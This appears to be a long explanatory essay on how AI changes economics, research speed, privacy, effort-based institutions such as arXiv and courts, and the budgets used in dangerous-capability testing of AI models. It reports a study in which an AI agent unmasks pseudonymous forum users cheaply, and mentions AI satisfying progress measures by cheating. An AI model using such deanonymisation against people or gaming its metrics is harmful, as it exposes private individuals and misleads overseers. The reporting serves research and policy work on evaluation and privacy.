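The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job leaves the time for the rest unchanged. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. For example, a ten-month project might have eight months of reading, design and analysis and two months of laboratory work. If AI did the eight months of work instantly, the project would still take two months, only five times faster than before.

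This calculation, known as Amdahl's law, assumes that the laboratory work doesn't change. Better designs might need fewer tests, which would shorten the two months. But AI may produce so many promising candidates that they have to wait for a free laboratory, much as AI-written proofs wait for readers and newly found software flaws wait for repairs.

### Adoption takes time too

Once a product works, people still have to decide to use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect its economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve very quickly, because companies have to turn the methods into products and organisations have to learn to use those products.

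Safety is one reason for delay. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Mistakes like this are hard to find without trying a tool in real hospitals, and regulators and hospitals have good reason to do that slowly.

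Organisations also have to change how they work. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they rearranged their factories around production lines. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so a company can't expect an AI to do a job from the manual alone.

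Figures from 2026 fit this argument fairly well. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

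There is a clear gap between what AI can do and what most businesses gain from it. These figures don't show that the gap will last for decades, because the early years of a fast change can look much like those of a slow one. A steady rise in the share of companies reporting higher profits would suggest that the argument is wrong about the pace.

The argument is also weaker where a company builds AI for its own use, such as speeding up its own AI research, because it doesn't have to persuade customers or wait for a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, so people who accept it can still disagree about how fast AI research will go.

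### What limits AI research?

AI researchers have to think of ideas and write code, but they also have to train models to find out which ideas work, which takes chips and time. AI that does the thinking could speed up research enormously if thinking is the main limit on progress, but if the main limit is experiments, most of the extra ideas will go untested until chips are available.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion of this between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. Patel says they disagree mainly about the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

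Erdil doubts that software alone would drive an explosion if the supply of chips were fixed and data roughly fixed. AIs would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use the same resources. Each improvement would have to help find the next, through many tenfold gains, before the improvements ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely, and gives a median date of 2040 for full automation.

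Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably a lot. He also expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly.

The best evidence for the faster view comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

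Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest. He concedes that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems and has rarely asked important new questions, but he thinks this matters less in AI research because companies mainly want methods that work and care little about theory. An AI that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very useful. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. That figure measures spending on AI, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the research went.

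Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest part, choosing a measure of progress that an AI can't satisfy by cheating. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he worked on with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in public datasets came from better filtering and better artificial text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other fields. Finding out where the progress came from required many experiments, and Patel says the study may have used as much as $100,000 of computing.

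More computing for experiments may also explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models was not the cause. But if AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra computing is counted.

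The calculation uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the amount of research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing available for experiments. With C fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 45 times as fast. Extra labour becomes less and less useful, but it never stops helping. Under Amdahl's law, there would be a fixed ceiling, because no amount of thinking could replace the experiments.

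Much of the dispute depends on which of these is closer to the truth. Researchers can sometimes test an idea on a small model instead of a large one, or think harder about which experiment to run. If they can keep doing this, progress could be rapid even with a fixed supply of chips. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and the only reliable way to find out is to train a large one. Experiments were already the main cost when METR's agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun.

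It also matters whether the acceleration compounds, with each advance speeding up the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if it does, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, because each further advance takes more effort than the last. He also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but that was in September, before METR published evidence that progress has sped up. Still, a single doubling doesn't show that another will follow, particularly if Anthropic was also giving its researchers many more chips.

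A much better test would be a period in which AI assistance grew while computing for experiments stayed the same. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has had such a period. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

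## Privacy and institutions that relied on effort

In most of the cases so far, the amount of human effort required stopped people from doing something useful. It has also stopped them from doing things that others didn't want them to do, such as piecing together a stranger's private life or sending a magazine hundreds of bad stories. These things took so long that nobody needed a rule against them.

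### Practical obscurity

People have some privacy because finding or combining information about them takes too much work. American lawyers call this "practical obscurity", a phrase the US Supreme Court used in 1989 when it let the FBI withhold a person's compiled criminal record from journalists. Much of the information was available in courthouse files around the country, but a journalist would have had to search them one courthouse at a time.

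Police in *United States v. Jones* had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. In 2012, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks used to take a large team and several vehicles, so police did it only in unusually important cases.

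### The tenfold test

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, calculated what it would cost the FBI to follow someone by different methods. An agent cost about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. Following someone secretly takes about five agents, so that one can cover any route the suspect takes. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to fit and another hour to remove, and the tracking service cost $40 a month. The total was $240, whether the tracking lasted a day or four weeks.

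| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 | $33,600 |
| Two agents in one car | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper on the suspect's car, followed by one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| "Stingray", which imitates a phone mast, carried in one car | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
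| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

They derived a rough test from these figures, under which a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes the same surveillance at least ten times cheaper. A beeper doesn't meet that threshold, because tracking with five cars costs only about 2.6 times as much. GPS does, because four weeks of tracking with a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much as with GPS.

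The test matches the Court's decisions, which in the 1980s allowed police to follow beepers on public roads without a warrant. But Bankston and Soltani chose the threshold with those decisions in mind, so the match is not independent evidence for it. Their argument about scale is stronger. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use when the Court decided *Jones*. Following that many people with teams of five would have taken 15,000 agents working around the clock, more than the 13,785 the FBI had.

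### Should legality depend on cost?

Judging surveillance by its cost seems to punish the police for becoming efficient. The Supreme Court had already raised this objection in one of the beeper cases, saying that it had never equated efficiency with unconstitutionality. If fingerprint matching became ten times cheaper, each match would reveal no more about a suspect than before. An expensive search can also be very intrusive. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome more efficient policing, but not a sudden increase in police power without new limits to prevent abuse. They also propose cost as one factor among several, which answers part of the objection.

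They admit that the tenfold line is "somewhat arbitrary", and small details can decide cases near it. By their figures, a day of tracking costs $240 by GPS and $2,720 by beeper, a ratio of about eleven. If agents took an hour and a half to fit either device and the same to remove it, the ratio would drop to about eight, and the suspect would lose the protection because the agents worked more slowly.

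The test can also miss gradual price cuts, because it compares each technique with the previous generation of technology. Two fivefold cuts in a row would both go undetected, although together they make surveillance 25 times cheaper. Conversely, if the price of a given AI ability falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, a court might have to count even last year's method as a new technique when it is done with this year's model.

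The figures also leave out the cost of reading what the police collect. In 2014, somebody still had to go through the records to learn anything from them, which gave people some protection even after the records became cheap to obtain. Language models reduce the cost of reading them too.

The Court has since extended protection without considering the cost of surveillance. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June. Police investigating a robbery had obtained about two hours of a man's phone location data from Google. The Court held by six votes to three that this was a search, reasoning that even two hours of such data can reveal deeply private activities. The tenfold test would have given the same result, because phone tracking is very cheap over any period. But the Fourth Amendment restrains only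 the government, so it offers no protection from a stalker, a company or a curious neighbour.

### Putting names to pseudonyms

Many people write online under invented names and assume nobody will bother to find out who they are. It has long been possible to identify someone from a few facts. By one well-known estimate, a zip code, date of birth and gender single out 87% of Americans. But earlier methods needed either neatly organised data, such as lists of film ratings, or hours of a skilled investigator's time.

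*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify people from their ordinary posts. The main test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a description of each user based on the posts. The agent could search the web and could decline to answer. It correctly identified 226 people and named the wrong person 25 times.

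The system correctly identified 67% of the people (its recall), and 90% of the answers it gave were right (its precision). The researchers also ran matching tests, in which the system had to find the same person's account in a fixed collection instead of on the open web.

| People to identify | Number | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, on the open web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
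| Academics on Reddit, on the open web | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice, on the open web | 36 | 25% | 90% |
| LinkedIn members, among 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Reddit users discussing films, among 9,781 accounts | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |
| Reddit users after a gap of a year, among 10,000 accounts | 5,000 | about a third | 99% |

For the LinkedIn members, an older method that relied on organised data had a recall of 0.1% at the same precision.

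Each profile in the open-web tests cost $1 to $4 to investigate. In the main test, that is about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification, including the cost of failed attempts. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the same work could take a dedicated human investigator hours, but they did not time anyone. Four hours at the FBI's $50 an hour would cost $200 per profile, 50 to 200 times as much as the agent. Unless people are far quicker than that, the agent costs well under a tenth as much.

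The difference matters most to people whom nobody would have bothered to investigate. Using AI to investigate all 89,000 active Hacker News accounts, at $1 to $4 each, would cost $89,000 to $356,000. A person spending four hours on each account would need nearly 180 years of full-time work. The researchers suggest that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would recognise, so AI mainly makes these investigations cheaper rather than newly possible.

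### How far the results apply

The 67% figure probably overstates the danger to careful people. Everyone in that test had been willing to publish a real name, and such people probably reveal more in their posts. Lermen and colleagues say that these edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They also split some Reddit users' histories into two artificial accounts, which are more alike than a person's official and secret accounts would be.

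People who write more are much easier to identify. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3% for people who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their history, and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. An account used once to ask an embarrassing question is therefore much safer than one used every day for years.

The only test on people who were meant to be anonymous used Anthropic's published transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. The researchers checked its matches by hand and judged nine correct and two wrong, but these counts are uncertain because there was no answer key. Nine out of 125 is a low rate, but Anthropic had partly redacted the transcripts.

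The matching tests also assumed that everyone had an account to find. An attacker might instead have 10,000 pseudonymous accounts, only 100 of which belong to people on the attacker's list. If the system correctly names 50 of those 100 but wrongly names someone for 1% of the other 9,900, it produces 50 right answers and 99 wrong ones. Requiring stronger evidence before naming anyone removes most of the errors, but the system then misses more people. In one simulation, Lermen and colleagues found that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

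Errors can also harm people who never wrote the posts, because a careless attacker may not check the answer.

### Effort as a price

Institutions have relied on effort too, mainly to limit demand for things they give away or sell cheaply. Economists call tedious requirements that do this "ordeals". Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that ordeals can direct public benefits to those who value them most, because other people won't put up with a queue or a long form.

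Suppose a fund offers $10,000 grants, and an application takes 20 hours. If applicants value their time at $30 an hour, applying takes $600 worth of their time and is worthwhile only with at least a 6% chance of success. If AI reduces the work to one hour, a 0.3% chance is enough. If all applicants have an equal chance, applying would remain worthwhile until there were about 17 applications per grant in the first case and 333 in the second. At half an hour per application, the time reviewers spend would rise from about 8 hours per grant to 167.

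Effort can also be a signal, revealing something about a person because it is harder for some people than for others. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree could help employers identify able workers even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people found it easier to complete. A carefully tailored cover letter works similarly. Someone who spends an evening on one probably wants that particular job, because few people could spend that long on every application. If a model can write 200 such letters for a few dollars, a good letter is no longer much evidence of interest.

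Neither method was ever very accurate. A long form discourages both people who hardly want a grant and people who want one badly but have two jobs, poor eyesight or little English. Making the form easier therefore brings in applications from both groups.

### Tasks that economists use to measure effort

Experimental economists often measure effort by paying people to do dull tasks, such as counting the zeros in a table. They assume that a person who gets more answers right has worked harder. *Artificial Effort* tested that assumption with 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model did eight common tasks 20 times.

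| Task | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding two numbers that add up to 10 | 98% |
| Decoding letters with a key | 94% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90% |
| Reading distorted text | 77% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37% |
| Counting zeros in a table | 27% |
| Solving a small Sudoku | 25% |

A participant who chose the best model for each task could have got 93% of the answers right, about 11 points more than with the best single model. Even the best models cost about a cent per answer. At a typical payment of 25 cents per correct answer, a participant would have made a profit with any of the models, from $2.66 to $3.92 for each set of 20.

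The low scores at the bottom of the table probably offer little protection. The researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and gave the model no tools. A cheating participant could allow more reasoning, or have an agent write a short program to solve the Sudoku.

The models' accuracy also barely changed with the incentives that these experiments depend on. It averaged between 68.1% and 68.6% whether the instructions offered a 50-cent bonus per correct answer, offered nothing, or told the model to act as a human participant. *Artificial Effort* suggests using this to detect cheating, since people usually respond to pay and also improve with practice or get tired. The study shows that cheating would be profitable, but it doesn't show how many participants cheat.

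### arXiv's cap

An early example is the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023, when it was receiving five times as many as usual (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). Software maintainers have had similar trouble with poor AI-written bug reports.

arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many independent papers a person could produce. Moderators stepped in only when somebody went far beyond it. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these months also brought almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

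On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. According to Gault (2026), arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It had stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, and threatened to ban people for a year if they submitted AI "slop".

*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. That was 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. We also can't tell from one month how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

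The cap might hardly affect the total number of papers, for two reasons. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns. It also affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers. These take up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. The cap could therefore save moderators a lot of work even if the total barely falls.

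It will also hold back some good work. Avasthi (2026), in a post that Claude helped to organise, argues that scientists with AI tools and automated laboratories can now move from one question to the next in days instead of months. Avasthi complains that arXiv set its limit by how much time its volunteers have, not by how much science people are doing. That is a fair description of the cap, but until arXiv finds another way to check papers, more submissions will mean longer waits or less careful checks.

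### More lawsuits without lawyers

Courts have fewer options than a magazine or a preprint server. US federal courts can't stop accepting cases for a month, and they need an act of Congress to get more permanent judgeships. For decades, the difficulty of suing without a lawyer partly protected them, because a plaintiff has to find the right legal basis for the case, state enough facts to support it and follow complicated rules.

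Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People representing themselves had brought around 11% of the cases for about two decades, but in the 2025 financial year they brought 16.8%. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main job is to write a clear account of what happened. There was no increase in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise.

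Each district court also had more to do. By spring 2025, self-represented cases together added 158% more entries to a court's records in their first 180 days than the average before AI. Each entry is a motion, a response, an order or something similar, and many need a judge's attention.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a very similar rise in self-representation, from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. The average number of self-represented cases per quarter rose by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number brought by lawyers fell by 3%. The growth has continued in employment lawsuits, where a law firm found that cases without a lawyer rose by 49% in 2025, as Strom (2026) reports in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

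Neither academic study proves that AI caused the increase. ChatGPT became available to everybody at once, so researchers can't compare courts with and without it. But both studies found signs of AI in the documents. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Among 800 complaints written before tools like ChatGPT were available, it gave one false alarm.

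### Abuse or access?

Submissions may rise because the same people are sending more, with or without good reason, or because new people are taking part now that the effort no longer stops them. The total alone doesn't show which, and institutions need to know because a per-person cap that deters the first group may do nothing about the second.

The court records offer the best evidence so far. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI drafting in self-represented complaints about civil rights and certain other federal laws. First-time plaintiffs filed a larger share of the flagged complaints than of the others, so a few habitual litigants are unlikely to account for them all. Some of these plaintiffs may have sued before, though, because "first-time" means only that their names had not appeared earlier in the sample.

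The new plaintiffs do not seem to be winning more often. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged ones cited considerably more legal authorities. Citations used to be a sign that someone had spent time on legal research, but they are a weaker sign if a model can add them with almost no effort.

This doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse, because the detector catches people who leave a model's wording largely unchanged, and they may have had weaker cases or taken less care from the start. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of self-represented cases as a whole.

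The number of successes can also rise while the success rate falls. Out of every 100 flagged complaints, about 39 were not dismissed. If AI enabled all 100 people to sue, 39 of them got further than they would have without it, and the court had 61 more cases to dismiss. Dismissal doesn't prove abuse either, since someone with a real grievance can choose the wrong court or leave out a necessary fact.

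The old system excluded people like Zhong, a self-represented litigant quoted in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, calls AI "a game changer" and has had some early success in court.

At arXiv, the evidence points more towards the same people submitting more papers. Boboris reports that submissions per author have risen sharply across open repositories. Some of that increase is padding, such as several thin papers made from one study, and some is the faster science that Avasthi describes. A monthly limit per person at least applies to those authors. It would do little for a court, where many of the extra cases come from people who have never sued before and may never sue again.

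## How large a budget a capability test should use

Before they release a new model, AI companies usually test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. Every such test has a budget, which limits the number of attempts at each task and the number of tokens, steps or hours in each attempt. A model can pass the test and still be dangerous if a criminal has a much larger budget than the testers did.

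### What a hundred failures rule out

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into a certain kind of network on each attempt. Testers who make 100 attempts will see no success about 90% of the time, because 0.999^100 is about 0.905. A user who makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed, since the chance that every attempt fails is about 1 in 22,000.

A run of failures limits how high the success rate is likely to be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if testers see no successes in n attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A hundred failures put the limit at about 3%, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures.

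Even that may not be enough if the user can make more attempts than the testers. To be 95% confident that someone with 10,000 attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, testers would need about 285,000 failures in a row. At $10 an attempt, roughly what AISI paid for its long cybersecurity runs, testing a single task would cost $2.85 million.

The 3/n rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. When testers spread their attempts over many tasks, the rule limits only the average success rate. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Each model had six attempts per flaw. With the standard software, only Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of the component, which it did for 21 flaws. Every other model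 failed to do so in all 246 attempts, which limits its average success rate to about 1.2%. But six failures on one flaw rule out only rates above 39%, so a model might still gain full control through one of the flaws a third of the time.

### When each attempt is too short

More attempts don't help if they all stop too early. No model finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so thousands of attempts at 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed. AISI finds that, roughly, a task a person could finish in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. AISI's long runs cost 20 cents per million tokens, so a billion tokens would cost $200 at that rate.

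Testers can check whether a limit is too low by looking at how fast the score is still rising when they reach it. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full limit with the score at half of it, and convert the difference into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens:

(score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

If the score rises from 40% to 42% over the last doubling of the budget, it is gaining 6.6 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak when it is below one point. By that standard, all ten models they tested on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because a time limit or badly designed agent software can also stop a model from improving.

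### What testers should report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against computation instead of one score. The low end shows what someone with little money could do with the model, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do.

The curve should show what the agent spent as well as what it was allowed to spend. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs by the same agent and model, and found that those using more of their budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still carried out their full 40 experiments, using methods that consumed less of it. The correlation doesn't show that making these runs spend more would have raised their scores.

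Readers also need to know how many attempts the agent had and which one counted. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the agent's answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer in runs without feedback lowered scores on most benchmarks. The stricter count is more realistic when a person misusing the agent can't tell which answer is right.

What the verifier counts as success matters as much as the budget. In ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, an agent has two hours to attack a program through a particular flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times through the specified flaw, but 226 times when attacks through other flaws also counted. The first figure is better for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but the second is better for judging danger, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

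Testers should also describe their elicitation, the effort they made to draw out the model's best performance. Only one model besides Mythos Preview has gained full control in ExploitBench, and it did so for two flaws and only with its own specialised software. Safety training can also hide an ability if the model refuses the test. Anthropic therefore uses a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for some assessments, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

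A report on a capability test should estimate how much a realistic malicious user would spend per success, including the cost of checking attempts. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, at $10 each. If the task is to break into a computer, the attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked, and a success costs $10,000 on average. If the task is to design a chemical and each design needs $5,000 of laboratory work to check, a success costs about $5 million. The same success rate is therefore much more alarming for the computer attack.

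### Why results go out of date

A test result can become misleading even if the model never changes. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Someone with $10,000 can make 1,000 attempts and has about a 10% chance of success. If the price of that level of ability falls 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, the same money buys 13,000 attempts and the chance rises to 73%.

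Most misusers would get that saving by switching to a newer model, because the list prices of existing models hardly fall. The old test may therefore still describe the old model fairly but become a poor guide to how many people can afford the ability. Cheap models can already be a concern. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest, as "High capability" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

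Testers can allow for falling prices by using a larger budget than any likely misuser has today. If they use ten times as much, a 13-fold annual fall in price would use up that margin in about 11 months. At 3.4-fold a year, the estimate for the market as a whole, it would last nearly two years. Testers should repeat the test before the margin runs out, and sooner if new agent software makes the model more capable or the company releases the model's weights.

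The companies' rules for retesting depend mainly on the calendar or on changes to the model. Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models every three to six months, which gives it a regular occasion to reconsider old results. Google's rule is to repeat the full assessment when a new version of a model is materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case for release. A fall in price meets neither condition, although Google says it may test more often if progress is faster than expected.

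### What the rules say about budgets

The companies' safety policies cover the aims of testing in more detail than its size. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google promises to seek "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" for its tests. (Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.) The section on risk assessment doesn't give a number of tokens or attempts. Google acknowledges there that others may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk", and concludes that its tests should be conservative.

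The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set no test budget either. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The policy does give some idea of what a misuser or a company might spend. One threshold concerns whether a model could replace a scarce specialist on a biological or chemical weapons team, such as "a program with millions of dollars available". Another concerns whether models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)".

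At $10 per attempt, a weapons team could make 100,000 attempts for $1 million. This would give it a 63% chance of at least one success even if each attempt had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. But checking that many designs in a laboratory would cost far more than the tokens, so the team could test only a small fraction of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company tests models "to measure the full extent of model capabilities". But AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as regarding "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as only a lower bound. These statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI keeps testing after release.

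Reports of individual tests more often give definite numbers. ExploitBench allows 300 steps per attempt, ExploitGym allows two hours, and Cheng and colleagues' test of attacks on financial contracts counts the best of eight attempts. Anthropic reported best-of-five results for some of its weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Five failures on a task rule out only per-attempt success rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence.

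ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, so that results are comparable. To find out how dangerous a model could be, AISI allows far more, including 100 million tokens for its simulated attacks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens don't let a model solve new tasks. METR usually runs each task six times, which is too few to detect rare successes on any one task, but its time horizons combine results from more than 200 tasks.

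The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to match their elicitation methods to the model's expected use and to "the capabilities of potential misuse actors", for example by adapting the amount of computation, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Appendix 3.2. The methods must also be at least state of the art. This is a better standard than a fixed number of tokens, which would soon be out of date, but it leaves each company to decide how well funded and skilled a misuser to assume.

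The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for methods that are "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A small test could do so for a model that is clearly too weak to pose the risk, but a few dozen failures by a leading model could not. According to the online encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also requires tests by independent outsiders, unless the company can't find a qualified tester or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

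Signing the code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026.

### The case against very large tests

Almost any model would look dangerous if the test budget were unlimited, because even a very weak model will get some answers right given enough attempts and a perfect verifier, as Pythia-160M did on the MATH problems. A test that counts one success in a million attempts may reveal little about what anyone could do with the model.

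Comparing the cost with that of the misuser's other options largely answers this objection. OpenAI's framework uses a similar test, under which the company tracks a kind of harm only if people could not already have caused it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools available in about 2021. If an attack costs $1 million with AI and $200,000 with hired hackers, the model adds little danger for now. But if the price of using AI fell 13-fold a year, the AI attack would be as cheap as the hackers in under eight months.

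Long tests also delay releases. OpenAI says it needs quick automated tests, backed up by occasional deeper ones, because it now releases models more often. Deadlines can also make tests worse. Anthropic used to require new tests every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests that year lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

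Testers outside the companies have even less time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some of them now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection that limits how much they can use the model. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks five times each, with 50 million tokens per run. At AISI's average of $10 a run, this costs only $5,000, but a connection that allows a million tokens a minute would take 17 days to process all 25 billion tokens.

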